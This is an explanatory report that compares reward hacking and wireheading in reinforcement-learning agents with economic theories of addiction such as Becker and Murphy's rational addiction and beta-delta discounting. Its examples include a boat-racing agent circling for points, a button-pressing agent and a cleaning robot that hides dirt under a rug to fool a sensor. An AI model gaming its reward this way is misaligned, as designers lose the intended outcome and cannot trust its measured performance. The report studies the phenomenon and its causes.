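# Reward Hacking as Rational Pursuit or Learning Failure: What the Economics of Addiction Shows About Wireheading

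## Reward, learned value and optimal behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Designers choose the reward to stand for something they want done. Reward hacking occurs when an agent collects a high reward without achieving what the designers wanted. Wireheading has several competing definitions, but it roughly means that an agent stimulates the reward signal directly instead of doing what the designers meant to reward.

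Suppose an agent has a job to do but can also press a button that gives it a small reward each time. It presses the button repeatedly and leaves the job undone. Whether this is a mistake depends on how much reward the agent could have received by doing something else, and on what it had learned about the alternatives. Economists have long had a similar disagreement about addiction, which some treat as an optimal plan and others as an error.

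In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent that found something close to the button in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but none for progress around it. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 per cent more than human players, and more than it could have scored by completing the course normally. The error was made by the people who had assumed that points would track progress in the race.

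### From reward to value

Researchers usually model an agent's environment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state and action determine the reward and the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action if the agent behaves partly at random.

A single reward is a poor guide to how good a policy is, because an action that pays nothing now may lead somewhere that pays well. Researchers therefore compare policies by their return, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

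G = r₁ + g r₂ + g² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and g is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At g = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps after the next one adds only about 0.35 to the return. Discounting keeps the return finite when an agent runs forever. The discount factor also sets how patient the agent is, and at g = 0 only the next reward counts. An optimal policy has the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over chance events.

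The agent does not start out knowing these returns. It has to estimate them from experience, and its running estimate is the value function: for each state s, a number V(s) for the return the agent expects from there on. Temporal-difference learning corrects the estimate after every step. If the agent leaves state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, then

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + g V(s′) − V(s) ]

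The term in brackets is the prediction error. V(s) is what the agent expected, and r + g V(s′) is what it observed, which consists of one actual reward plus its estimate of the rest. The step size α, a fraction such as 0.1, sets how far the estimate moves. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), the neuroscientist Redish warns against equating this error with pleasure. The error is the difference between expectation and observation, so it falls to zero and learning stops once the estimates are right, however large the reward.

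Consider an agent that only presses a button, receives a reward of 1 each time and stays in the same state. With g = 0.9, α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of 0, the first press gives an error of 1 and raises the estimate to 0.5. The second gives an error of 1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = 0.95 and raises it to 0.975. Each error is 5 per cent smaller than the one before. The estimate approaches 10, where the error is zero because 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

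To choose between actions, an agent needs an estimate for each action in each state, which researchers write Q(s, a). Q-learning, a widely used form of temporal-difference learning, makes the same kind of correction but assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action in the next state:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + g max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally tries one at random. Q-learning provably converges to the true optimal values if a table holds a separate estimate for every state and action, α shrinks at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state. If it stops trying an action, it may never learn what that action is worth. It can also learn a wrong value, even for an action it takes constantly, if something corrupts the prediction error.

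### The given reward and the intended objective

These equations do not include what the designer wants. The given reward is the signal that the agent trains on, or that someone uses to evaluate it. The intended objective is what the designer wanted that signal to represent. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, built a simulated cleaning robot for which the two deliberately differ. The robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four dirty cells and gets reward from a cheap sensor for cells that do not look dirty. It can vacuum up dirt and carry it to a bin, or cover it with a rug.

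Osei wrote two policies by hand, one that always hides dirt and one that always delivers it, and ran both on 20 random layouts. Their final sensor scores averaged 24.0 and 23.9, respectively, but the hiding policy disposed of no dirt, while the delivery policy disposed of 3.6 units on average. Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor reward, with a small bonus for moving towards the dirt or the bin, and it also ended up delivering no dirt.

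*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) turns the distinction into a test. A change of policy induces reward hacking if it raises the return under the training reward and lowers the return under the intended one. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two possible sources of this gap, a flawed scoring rule and a reasonable rule in a loosely constrained environment, where a bug or an omission lets the agent skip the challenge. The boundary between them is fuzzy because reward and environment together define the task, but the designer corrects the first by rewriting the reward and the second by fixing the environment.

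*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) defines rationality as "a consistent plan to maximize utility over time". A plan can meet that standard even if its goal is terrible. This report likewise uses "rational" to mean only that an action is the best one for a stated goal, given stated beliefs. An agent that wrongly believes pressing the button yields the most reward acts rationally when it presses it, but gets less reward than it could. To find out whether such an agent is making a mistake about reward, we have to compare its policy with the true returns under the given reward, not with the agent's own estimates.

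### The button problem

A two-state example is enough to make that comparison numerically. In state A, the agent chooses between pressing and working. Pressing gives a reward of 1 and leaves the agent in A. Working gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent to state B, where it receives a reward of R for the finished work and returns to A. The designer wants only the work done, so pressing has no value under the intended objective.

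An agent that always presses collects 1 at every step, and its return from A is

1 + g + g² + … = 1/(1 − g)

An agent that always works collects nothing, then R, then nothing, then R again:

gR + g³R + g⁵R + … = gR/(1 − g²)

Since 1 − g² equals (1 − g)(1 + g), pressing is optimal when 1 + g ≥ gR. One round of work is worth gR at the start, and two presses are worth 1 + g. Both take two steps and end with the agent in A, so it should repeat whichever is worth more, and mixing the two never does better.

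At g = 0.9, always pressing is worth 10 and always working is worth 4.74R. The threshold is R = 1.9/0.9, or 2.11.

| Reward for finished work (R) | Always press | Always work | Optimal policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4.74 | Press |
| 2 | 10 | 9.47 | Press |
| 3 | 10 | 14.21 | Work |

Setting R at 2, double the reward for pressing, is not quite enough to make the agent work, because work takes twice as long and its reward comes at the end. The threshold falls as the agent becomes more patient, from 3 at g = 0.5 to 2.01 at g = 0.99. It never drops below 2, so if R is lower than that, the agent keeps pressing however patient it is.

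Small estimation errors can also greatly reduce an agent's return. At R = 3 and g = 0.9, working is worth 14.21, and a single press followed by optimal behaviour is worth 1 + 0.9 × 14.21 = 13.79. The difference is only 0.42, so an agent that valued work correctly but overestimated the press by a little over 3 per cent would press. If it made the same choice every time, its return would fall to 10.

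The label that fits the agent also depends on the threshold. At R = 2, switching from working to pressing raises the return under the given reward from 9.47 to 10 and cuts the intended return to zero, which is reward hacking by the test in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. At R = 3, the same switch lowers both returns and so fails the test. Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, call behaviour addictive when an agent compulsively pursues short-term reward at the expense of its long-term total. An agent that always presses fits this definition at R = 3 but not at R = 2, where always pressing gives the highest possible long-term total.

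### Why an agent might press

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) attributes such exploits to a misspecified task "rather than any flaw in the RL algorithm". In its account of CoastRunners, the reward for targets changed the optimal policy from racing to circling. The same diagnosis fits the button at R = 2, but it does not fit every agent that behaves this way, as an undergraduate teaching exercise shows.

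Jueng (2026), in *Q-Learning Lab*, trained agents on a small grid where reaching the goal, eight steps from the start, gives a reward of 10. Two pits lie four steps from the start, and falling into one ends the episode, normally with a penalty of 10. Every other step carries a penalty of 0.1, and the discount factor is 0.95. Jueng replaced the pit penalty with a reward of 5, then 20, and at both settings the agents learned to head for a pit in all ten training runs.

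When the pit's reward was 20, the agents were right to enter it, because the best policy under the given reward ends in a pit and is worth 16.86. When the reward was 5, the pit route was worth about 4.0 and the route to the goal 6.38, but the agents had fallen into the nearby pits so often that the value of the goal rarely propagated back to the start. Ending in a pit becomes optimal only when its reward exceeds 7.774. Jueng admits to having at first misread the case with a reward of 5 as reward hacking, an easy mistake for anyone who watches the behaviour without computing the optimum.

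An agent may likewise keep pressing the button for any of three reasons. In optimal exploitation, pressing is part of the best policy under the given reward, as it is when R is 2. In distorted value learning, a fault in learning makes the agent overestimate the button's return. In an exploration trap, the agent settles on the button because it has not tried work often enough to learn that work yields more reward.

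Redish's model of drug addiction is an example of distorted value learning, and Redish explicitly contrasts it with the rational addict of economics. The cleaning robot shows how an exploration trap might arise. As Osei points out, hiding dirt takes one action. To dispose of it properly, the robot must reach the dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and drop it there, a sequence that random exploration seldom completes.

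These causes can occur together. An agent that overrates the button will also try work less often, so distorted learning can produce an exploration trap. At R = 2, an agent with badly distorted estimates may also press the button and be right by luck. Showing that pressing is optimal therefore does not show that the agent learned its values correctly.

Research on human addiction suggests that the three may not cover everything either. According to *Contingency Management and Deliberative Decision-Making Processes*, continued drug use can arise from errors at several points in the decision system. Habit theories, reviewed in *Relative expected value of drugs versus competing rewards underpins vulnerability*, hold that drug-related cues can trigger drug-seeking without any forethought about consequences.

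Artificial agents' behaviour can also have other explanations. Suppose a designer trains an agent while R is 1.5, stops the training, and then raises R to 3. The agent will keep pressing, although its estimates were correct when it formed them and it had tried both actions thoroughly. Some training methods also adjust the policy directly, without using a value function when the agent acts. If such an agent presses the button at R = 3, there may be no mistaken estimate of the button's value.

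## Addiction as an optimal plan: the Becker and Murphy model

In the button problem, each press yields a reward of 1, however many times the agent has pressed before. With drugs, past use changes both how much the next dose is worth and how bad it is to go without. Becker and Murphy, economists at the University of Chicago, built their 1988 model around this effect of past use. In their model, the addict understands how the habit builds up and what harm it will do, and takes the drug because a life with it has higher utility than a life without it. In economics, utility measures how strongly a person prefers an outcome, and it plays the same part in the model as the given reward does for an artificial agent.

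### Stable tastes and consumption capital

The model grew out of a proposal by Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, to treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and to look for changes in prices and incomes behind every change in behaviour. They thought it explained very little to say that someone smokes more each year because they have acquired a stronger taste for smoking.

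Some of these prices are implicit. In Stigler and Becker's account, people use heroin or concert tickets to produce what they want, which is euphoria or the appreciation of music. They produce it from purchased goods, time and a stock of accumulated experience called consumption capital. Listening to music adds to the stock, so later hours of listening yield more appreciation and its effective price falls. Stigler and Becker call this beneficial addiction. Using heroin reduces the stock, so each unit of euphoria takes more heroin to produce.

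If the heroin needed for a given amount of euphoria doubles and the user settles for 20 per cent less euphoria, heroin use rises by 60 per cent with no change in tastes. If the user gave up more than half of the euphoria, heroin use would fall. Stigler and Becker therefore regard insensitivity to price as the cause of heroin addiction, where others had regarded it as the effect.

The 1988 model keeps consumption capital but puts it directly into the utility function, and it treats a harmful habit as adding to the stock. It also gives impatience a much larger role. Stigler and Becker had held in a footnote that stable preferences, applied consistently, imply no discounting of the future.

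### The lifetime problem

At time t, a person consumes an amount c(t) of the addictive good and an amount y(t) of everything else, and receives utility u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]. The third quantity, S, is the stock of past consumption. It grows with use and decays at a rate δ:

dS/dt = c(t) − δS(t)

Becker and Murphy also allow the person to spend money on speeding up or slowing down the decay, but they drop this for most of the analysis. In *Stochastic Control of Addiction with State-Dependent Jump Relapse*, Aissi, Ciotir and colleagues (2026) extend the model to include random relapses. They also state the original model in separate time periods, where next period's stock is (1 − δ)S + c. If δ is 0.2, one unit consumed now adds 1 to the next period's stock, 0.8 to the stock one period later, and about 0.11 ten periods after the first. Someone who consumes one unit every period ends up with a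 stock of 5, where decay offsets consumption.

The person chooses c and y over a whole lifetime to maximise

∫ e^(−σt) u[y(t), c(t), S(t)] dt

Total spending, discounted at the interest rate, cannot exceed initial wealth plus lifetime earnings. Earnings may also depend on S, since heavy drinking can make a person less productive at work. The rate of time preference, σ, measures impatience, as the discount factor g does. Over one unit of time, g equals e^(−σ), so σ = 0.1 gives a g of about 0.90 and σ = 0.3 gives about 0.74.

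In the language of reinforcement learning, S and wealth make up the state, c and y are the actions, and u is the reward. The large difference is that the person in this model has nothing to learn, because they start out knowing how the stock builds up, how it will affect later utility, and which policy is best.

A larger stock of past consumption can lower a person's utility while increasing the gain from consuming more. Suppose a light smoker has a utility of 10 without a cigarette and 11 with one, while a heavy smoker has 4 without and 7 with. The heavy smoker gets less utility from the same level of smoking, 7 rather than 11, which is tolerance. But a cigarette adds 3 to the heavy smoker's utility and only 1 to the light smoker's. The larger stock has raised the marginal utility of smoking, meaning the gain from one more unit. This increase drives reinforcement, the tendency of consumption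 now to increase consumption later.

### The full price of a harmful good

A person buying an ordinary good stops when the last unit is worth just its market price. For an addictive good, Becker and Murphy use a full price instead, which adjusts the market price for the money value of the later effects of one more unit of stock. These effects raise the full price of a harmful good above its market price and lower that of a beneficial good, such as jogging, below it.

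The future part is easy to calculate in a simple case. Let each unit of stock do a constant harm h per year, for ever. The extra unit decays at rate δ and the person discounts at rate σ, so the total harm, seen from today, is

h/(σ + δ)

With δ = 0.2, this comes to 3.3h for a person with σ = 0.1 and 2h for a person with σ = 0.3, and it approaches zero as σ grows. If two people pay the same price for a packet of cigarettes, the less patient one therefore faces a lower full price. A faster decay rate also lowers the full price, because the damage does not last as long.

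### The condition for addiction

Becker and Murphy call a person potentially addicted to a good if consuming more of it now would lead them to consume more later, a property known as adjacent complementarity. This requires marginal utility to rise with the stock of past consumption, but that alone is not enough. If each addition to the stock does more harm than the one before, the good's full price also rises with the stock, and adjacent complementarity holds only if marginal utility rises faster.

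To compare the two, Becker and Murphy let the person choose y optimally and then approximate what remains with a quadratic function of c and S:

F = α_c c + α_s S + ½α_cc c² + ½α_ss S² + α_cs cS − μpc

Here p is the market price and μ is the marginal utility of wealth, which converts money into utility. The α's are constants that describe tastes and earnings, and are unrelated to the step size in Q-learning. α_cc is negative because each further unit of consumption brings less benefit, and α_ss is negative because each further unit of the stock does more harm. A positive α_cs means that the stock raises the marginal utility of consumption. To keep the algebra manageable, Becker and Murphy also assume an infinite life, a constant price and an interest rate equal to σ.

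Let a be the lifetime value of one more unit of stock, which is negative for a harmful good. Two conditions hold along the best plan. The net gain from consuming slightly more must be zero, and a must change over time in line with discounting, decay and the harm done along the way. Writing F_c and F_S for the effects on F of a little more c or S, these are

F_c + a = 0

da/dt = (σ + δ)a − F_S

Eliminating a, and replacing c with dS/dt + δS, leaves a single equation for the stock:

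S″ − σS′ − BS = constant

B = δ(σ + δ) + α_ss/α_cc + (σ + 2δ)α_cs/α_cc

Its solutions grow or shrink exponentially at the rates λ = [σ ± √(σ² + 4B)]/2. Becker and Murphy discard the larger rate, which would make consumption grow too fast to be part of any optimal plan. As Dragone and Raggi (2021), in *Resolving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, point out, infinitely many paths satisfy the equation and only one of them is the solution to the person's problem. With the smaller rate, and with S* for the steady state at which consumption just replaces decay, the optimal plan is

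S(t) = S* + (S₀ − S*)e^(λt)

c(t) = (δ + λ)S(t) − λS*

Consumption increases with the stock when δ + λ is positive. Substituting the formula for λ turns this into the condition for potential addiction:

(σ + 2δ)α_cs > −α_ss

The left side is the strength of the link between past consumption and present marginal utility, weighted by impatience and decay. The right side is the speed at which the harm accelerates. Impatience favours addiction, but the condition can hold without it, at σ = 0. For someone who ignores the future completely, any positive α_cs is enough.

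The role of δ is less intuitive. *A neuroeconomic theory of bidirectional synaptic plasticity and addiction* (2011) says that the people predicted to become addicted to harmful drugs under the model are both short-sighted and good at recovering from the damage. Someone who recovers quickly suffers less lasting harm from keeping up the habit.

By this definition, an agent that presses the button forever at R = 2 is not addicted. Each press returns it to state A with the same choice as before, so past presses do not make the next one more attractive. Conversely, Becker and Murphy's addict does not meet Behzadan and colleagues' definition of addictive behaviour, because the addict's plan already maximises the discounted total.

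### The same tastes with two rates of impatience

This original calculation compares two people who differ only in σ. Both have α_cc = −1, α_ss = −0.1, α_cs = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, with time in years. These numbers are not estimates for any real drug.

| | More patient | Less patient |
|---|---|---|
| Time preference, σ | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| (σ + 2δ)α_cs | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| −α_ss | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.01 | −0.01 |
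| Growth rate of deviations, λ | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Extra consumption per extra unit of stock, δ + λ | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Steady state | Stable | Unstable |

Both people meet the condition for potential addiction. For the more patient person, an extra unit of stock raises yearly consumption by 0.14 units and yearly decay by 0.2, so the stock drifts back to its steady state. Half of the deviation disappears in about 11 years. For the less patient person, consumption rises by 0.24 units, which is more than decay removes, so the stock moves away from the steady state and the deviation doubles about every 18 years. A small deviation below the steady state grows in the same way until the person stops consuming.

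The switch from stable to unstable comes at σ = 0.2. In the model, these two people have the same tastes and both are carrying out their best plan. An observer who saw one return to moderate use and the other escalate might well conclude that they had different tastes, or that one had lost control.

Becker and Murphy regard unstable steady states as essential to explaining strong addictions. In a purely quadratic model, consumption above such a point would rise indefinitely, so they also consider a version in which complementarity weakens at high stocks. This version has a second, stable steady state at a high level of use. Few people then remain light users, because consumption moves towards either zero or the high level. They see this pattern in cigarettes and cocaine, and a more continuous spread in alcohol, which they take to be addictive for fewer people.

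A temporary event can also have a permanent effect. In one of Becker and Murphy's examples, a soldier starts taking heroin under the stress of the Vietnam War. The stress raises the drug's marginal utility, and by the time it ends the soldier may have built up enough stock to be past the unstable point. Continued use is then the best plan, even though the same person would have ended up abstaining without the war. Most veterans did give up drugs when they came home, which is consistent with the model if their stocks had stayed below the unstable point.

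### Why strong addictions end abruptly

When reinforcement is strong enough, the utility function is no longer concave in c and S together. The smooth solution above then no longer applies, and moderate consumption can be worse than either extreme. A smoker gets more out of smoking now if they will smoke heavily next year, but has little reason to build up the stock if they will have quit by then.

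When consumption cannot exceed some ceiling, Becker and Murphy find a critical stock that separates two plans. The best plan just above it is to consume enough to keep the stock growing, while the best plan just below it is to let the stock run down. If the gap between the two plans is wide enough, a person below the critical stock stops at once. A small rise in price, or an event that slightly reduces the stock, can therefore turn a heavy user into an abstainer. In the numerical example, with σ = 0.1 and a ceiling on consumption, raising α_cs from 0.3 to 0.33 is enough to do this.

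In the model, an addict who quits "cold turkey" accepts a large short-term loss in exchange for a larger long-term gain. This explanation does not assume that the addict is too weak-willed to cut down gradually. An addict may also put off quitting while trying clinics or chewing gum in search of a less painful method, so failed attempts do not refute the theory.

Explaining binges requires a second stock in the model. In Becker and Murphy's example of overeating, "eating capital" builds up and decays quickly and makes eating more attractive, while weight changes slowly and makes eating less attractive. Eating rises with eating capital until weight has increased enough to reduce it, then falls until the person has lost enough weight for the cycle to begin again.

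### Permanent and temporary price changes

If present and future consumption reinforce each other, a lasting price rise reduces consumption today in two ways. It makes the good more expensive now, and it lowers future consumption, which makes consuming now less worthwhile. A temporary rise has little of the second effect. The response to a permanent rise also grows over time, as lower consumption gradually reduces the stock.

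For the more patient person in the table, a permanent price rise cuts consumption 1.85 times as much immediately, and 6 times as much in the long run, as a rise of the same size that lasts only a moment. This calculation holds the marginal utility of wealth constant, as Becker and Murphy do. If α_cs were 0.2 instead of 0.3, past consumption would have no effect on present consumption, and the permanent rise would cut consumption by the same amount as the momentary one, both immediately and in the long run.

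This reverses part of the earlier theory, in which Stigler and Becker expected a tax on heroin or cigarettes to have a relatively small effect on use by addicts. Becker and Murphy expect long-run demand to respond more to price for addictive goods than for others, and they suggest that the modest first-year response has misled people into thinking that addicts ignore prices. *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (Becker, Grossman and Murphy, 1990) estimates responses that follow the predicted order. When the price rises by 10 per cent, estimated cigarette consumption falls by 3 per cent if the rise lasts one period, and by 4 per cent at first and 7.5 per cent eventually if it is permanent.

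The model also predicts that an announced price rise will reduce consumption before the rise takes effect, because someone who expects to smoke less next year has less reason to maintain the stock this year. A myopic addict, who looks only at past consumption and current prices, would not react until the price changed. Becker and Murphy therefore treat this prediction as a main way to distinguish rational addicts from myopic ones.

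### What "rational" claims

Becker and Murphy define rationality as having a consistent plan, which depends on foresight and stable preferences. The utility function stays the same throughout life, and only the stock that enters it changes. The plan is consistent because the person discounts the future at a constant rate. As Dragone and Raggi note, such a person carries out the original plan unless new information arrives, so failures of self-control do not occur.

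The model does not imply that addicts' preferences are good or that addicts are happy. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) described people as maximising welfare "as they conceive it", whether they are selfish, altruistic, spiteful or masochistic. Becker and Murphy accept that people often become addicted because a death, a divorce or another event has made them miserable. They claim only that these people would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming the drug. When a smoker says "I want to quit but can't", Becker and Murphy take this to mean that the smoker has not yet found a way to quit whose long-term benefits sufficiently exceed its short-term costs.

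The theory also places no limit on impatience. Becker and Murphy call theirs "a weak concept of rationality" and ask whether someone who largely neglects the future deserves to be called rational. In the button problem with R = 2.5, pressing is optimal for an agent with g = 0.5 and a mistake for an agent with g = 0.9. A critic who thinks the first agent should work is objecting to its discount factor, since its plan is optimal given that factor.

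Becker and Murphy answer that σ need not stand for impatience. For a person who does not discount the future but has only n years left to live, 1/n is roughly equivalent to a rate of time preference. Older people should then be more prone to addiction, other things being equal, though Becker and Murphy add that they seldom are. *Smoking Kills* (Strulik, 2017) argues that the assumption of an infinite life, which Becker and Murphy introduced for simplicity, is crucial to their results. When life is finite and smoking can shorten it, Strulik's fully rational addicts consume most just before they die, whereas actual smoking in the United States peaks at around the age of 40.

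The comparison with reward hacking is also limited because nobody designed the addict's utility function, so it cannot depart from an intended objective. In Becker and Murphy's model, the addict bears the harm of lower utility and earnings later in life, and has already taken it into account. When an agent presses the button at R = 2, the designer bears the loss, which does not enter the agent's return.

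If addicts plan in this way, their behaviour calls for no more government attention than any other purchase. Røgeberg (2020) spells out this implication in *Addiction Classics*, then argues that the theory is a poor guide to why people become addicted and how much addiction harms them. In *Rational addiction theory*, Melberg and Røgeberg (2010) surveyed academics who had contributed to the theory. Most called the literature a success that demonstrated the power of economic reasoning, but also thought the empirical evidence for the theory was weak.

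## Addiction as a mistake: rival economic models and the tests between them

Becker and Murphy's addict looks ahead, makes a plan and follows it. But a smoker may foresee exactly what another year of cigarettes will do, plan to stop in January, and then decide in January to wait until February. The two main rival models keep the assumption of foresight but drop the assumption that people reliably follow their plans.

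### Planning to stop tomorrow

Gruber and Köszegi (2001), in *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, kept Becker and Murphy's stock of past consumption and changed the discounting. With a constant discount factor g, a person makes the same trade-off between two neighbouring periods however far away they are. Gruber and Köszegi's smoker instead maximises

u₀ + β(g u₁ + g² u₂ + g³ u₃ + …)

Here u₀ is utility now, u₁ is utility in the next period, and β is a number between 0 and 1. Economists usually write δ for g, so they call this beta-delta discounting. A year counts g times as much as the year before it when both are in the future, but only βg times as much once the earlier year has arrived. The person's preference between them can therefore reverse just because time has passed, which economists call time inconsistency.

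The button problem shows the effect when R is 3, g is 0.9 and β is 0.5. With these values of R and g, working is optimal under constant discounting. When the agent plans its next step, β applies equally to both options, so working (14.21) is worth more than pressing once more and then working (13.79). When that step arrives, pressing gives a reward of 1 at full weight, and all later rewards count half. Pressing once and then working is now worth 1 + 0.5 × 12.79 = 7.39, while working at once is worth 0.5 × 14.21 = 7.11. The agent presses, then faces the same comparison at every later step, so it presses forever. Its return at constant discounting is 10 instead of 14.21, although it estimated all the rewards correctly.

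The agent's expectations about its own behavior also matter. A naive agent believes at every step that it will start working at the next one. A sophisticated agent foresees that it will keep pressing the button, and values that future at 1 + 0.5 × 9 = 5.5. It would therefore sacrifice up to 1.89 units of present reward for a device that removed the button after one last press. An agent with constant discounting would sacrifice nothing for the device, because it never expects to choose badly later.

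In the smoking model, present bias also makes addiction easier to fall into. Consumption reinforces itself only if past use raises present craving by more than a threshold, which for a sophisticated smoker is proportional to β. At β = 0.7, the threshold is 30 per cent lower than for a consistent smoker with the same g. The psychological studies that Gruber and Köszegi cite mostly imply a β above 0.5.

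The two models imply very different cigarette taxes. If smokers follow consistent plans, the tax should cover only the harm they do to other people. In Gruber and Köszegi's model, smokers also harm their later selves, by about $30 a pack at standard values of a life, or 100 times the estimated harm to others. Even modest time inconsistency raised the best tax in their simulations by at least a dollar a pack.

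### Cues and the hot mode

A smoker with beta-delta preferences wants the cigarette at the moment of lighting it. Bernheim and Rangel (2005), in *From neuroscience to public policy*, describe a person who may not want it even then. They distinguish a fast brain mechanism that learns which actions tend to bring short-term reward from slower reasoning that can overrule it. In their account, addictive drugs act directly on the fast mechanism and disrupt its forecasts. Redish's learning model puts this idea into equations.

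In Bernheim and Rangel's economic model, a person in a "cold" mode weighs the consequences of taking a drug much as Becker and Murphy's addict does. A cue connected with past use, such as a familiar street or a stressful day, can switch the person into a "hot" mode, in which they take the drug regardless of their preferences. Past use and a way of life full of cues both make this switch more likely. In the cold mode, the person knows this and can prepare, for instance by moving house or entering a clinic. The model therefore treats consumption as "sometimes rational, and sometimes a cue-triggered mistake".

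A small daily risk of this kind can make most attempts to quit fail. Bernheim and Rangel report that in 2000, 70 per cent of American smokers wanted to quit completely and 41 per cent stopped for at least a day, but only 4.7 per cent, about one in nine of those who stopped, abstained for more than three months. If quitters always preferred abstinence in the cold mode, a 2.4 per cent chance of a hot episode each day would produce this failure rate over 90 days.

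A constant daily chance of failure is too simple, however. It implies that fewer than one in six attempts would fail in the first week, whereas Gruber and Köszegi cite 54 per cent for serious attempts. The risk would have to start much higher and fall as abstinence continued.

The model also offers an alternative to Becker and Murphy's explanation of the Vietnam veterans who gave up heroin. Bernheim and Rangel point out that veterans addicted at the end of the war relapsed much less than other young male addicts, and suggest that the veterans encountered fewer reminders of the drug at home. The low relapse rate fits both explanations.

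Bernheim and Rangel are also warier of taxes than Gruber and Köszegi. A higher price does not deter someone in the hot mode, but it leaves them with less money for everything else. Bernheim and Rangel argue that taxes on addictive goods can do more harm than good, even when people consume too much. They favour measures that suppress cues, such as limits on advertising.

### Do smokers react to future prices?

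Economists first tested the rational model against a simple habit model, in which people ignore the future. Becker and colleagues used yearly cigarette sales and prices in the American states from 1955 to 1985 to check whether smoking fell before prices rose. They estimated that a 10 per cent price rise lasting one period lowers consumption by about 0.7 per cent in the period before it and by 1.5 per cent in the period after.

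Gruber and Köszegi doubted that smokers could have known about these price rises. Of 160 changes in state cigarette taxes between 1973 and 1996, legislatures passed only eight at least a year in advance. The data also recorded sales by wholesalers, which can rise before a tax increase as people stock up. If prices rose fastest in states where smoking was already declining, next year's price would be correlated with this year's smoking even if nobody looked ahead. When Gruber and Köszegi replaced prices with taxes and allowed each state its own trend, the sign reversed, and higher taxes next year were associated with more smoking this year.

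They designed a better test using the gap between when a tax increase passed and when it took effect. For 68 of the increases, this gap was at least a month, during which smokers could know about the increase but still paid the old price. To measure smoking itself, they used American birth certificates from 1989 to 1996, which recorded how much the mother smoked. With about four million births a year, they typically had 5,320 women for each state and month. They examined how smoking varied with both the tax in force and the tax already passed, allowing for fixed differences between states and between months.

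The women smoked less once a legislature had passed a tax, before they had to pay it. For a tax that would raise the price by 10 per cent, the estimated fall was 1.8 per cent, or 1.5 per cent when the estimate allowed each state its own trend. Wholesale sales rose instead, so sales figures alone would not have revealed the fall in smoking. After California announced a rise from 10 to 35 cents a pack, monthly sales went from 6.68 packs per person in November 1988 to 8.71 in December, then dropped to about 6.

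The sample is unusual, because women who smoke late in pregnancy may react differently from other smokers. They may also have been less willing to admit smoking while a tax was in the news. Gruber and Köszegi found no wave of anti-smoking advertising in Boston newspapers before two Massachusetts tax rises, and the response depended on the size of the tax rather than simply on whether the tax changed. Neither check is conclusive, but together with the main result they make it hard to argue that smokers ignore the future entirely.

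This result does not show that smokers are time-consistent, because Gruber and Köszegi's model predicts nearly the same response. A smoker with β below 1 also knows that a higher price will make their later self smoke less, so they have the same reason to cut down early as Becker and Murphy's addict. In principle, comparing responses to price changes at different distances in the future would reveal β, but the estimate of the overall response was only 2.3 times its standard error, too imprecise to break down by distance.

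### The milk problem

Another defect of the older test, which uses yearly data, is that it can make ordinary foods look addictive. When Auld and Grootendorst (2004) applied it to Canadian data, the results suggested that people were rationally addicted to milk, eggs and oranges, and milk even appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

In the standard test, economists regress this year's consumption on last year's and next year's, and treat a positive coefficient on next year's as a sign of planning. But any series that changes slowly will produce a positive coefficient. Suppose that, without any planning, each year's deviation from average consumption is 0.9 times the previous year's plus random noise. Both coefficients will then be 0.9/(1 + 0.9²), or about 0.50. They would be similar for an addict who planned ahead and barely discounted the future.

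Careful economists use past and future prices to isolate the part of consumption they want to study, instead of running this simple regression. Auld and Grootendorst's simulations showed that false positives remain likely when consumption is highly persistent, or when even a little of the price variation is a response to demand. They concluded that such data will often not be enough to tell rational addiction from persistence.

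Dragone and Raggi trace the problem to the equation, which does not pick out the one path that solves the addict's problem. Their alternative leaves out next year's consumption and explains this year's by last year's consumption and by past, present and future prices. They tried it on simulated consumers who were persistent but never looked ahead, and it correctly found no effect of future prices. They then returned to the Canadian data, with these results (standard errors in brackets):

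| Good | Effect of last year's consumption | Effect of this year's price | Effect of next year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigarettes | 0.879 | −0.093 | −0.140 (0.015) |
| Milk | 0.772 | −0.478 | 0.285 (0.169) |
| Eggs | 0.832 | −0.087 | 0.021 (0.050) |
| Oranges | 0.751 | −0.634 | 0.136 (0.120) |

Consumption of all four goods is persistent, but only cigarettes show a clear response to next year's price. Dragone and Raggi conclude that cigarettes are rationally addictive and the foods are not. This is convincing for eggs but less so for milk, where the estimated response is 1.7 standard errors from zero, just short of statistical significance. Because they treat any response to future prices, up or down, as evidence of looking ahead, milk might have passed again with a few more years of data.

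The repair also does not settle the dispute with Gruber and Köszegi. Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that the consistent and inconsistent models lead to solutions of the same form, so the consumers of a good that passes their test could be either consistent or inconsistent.

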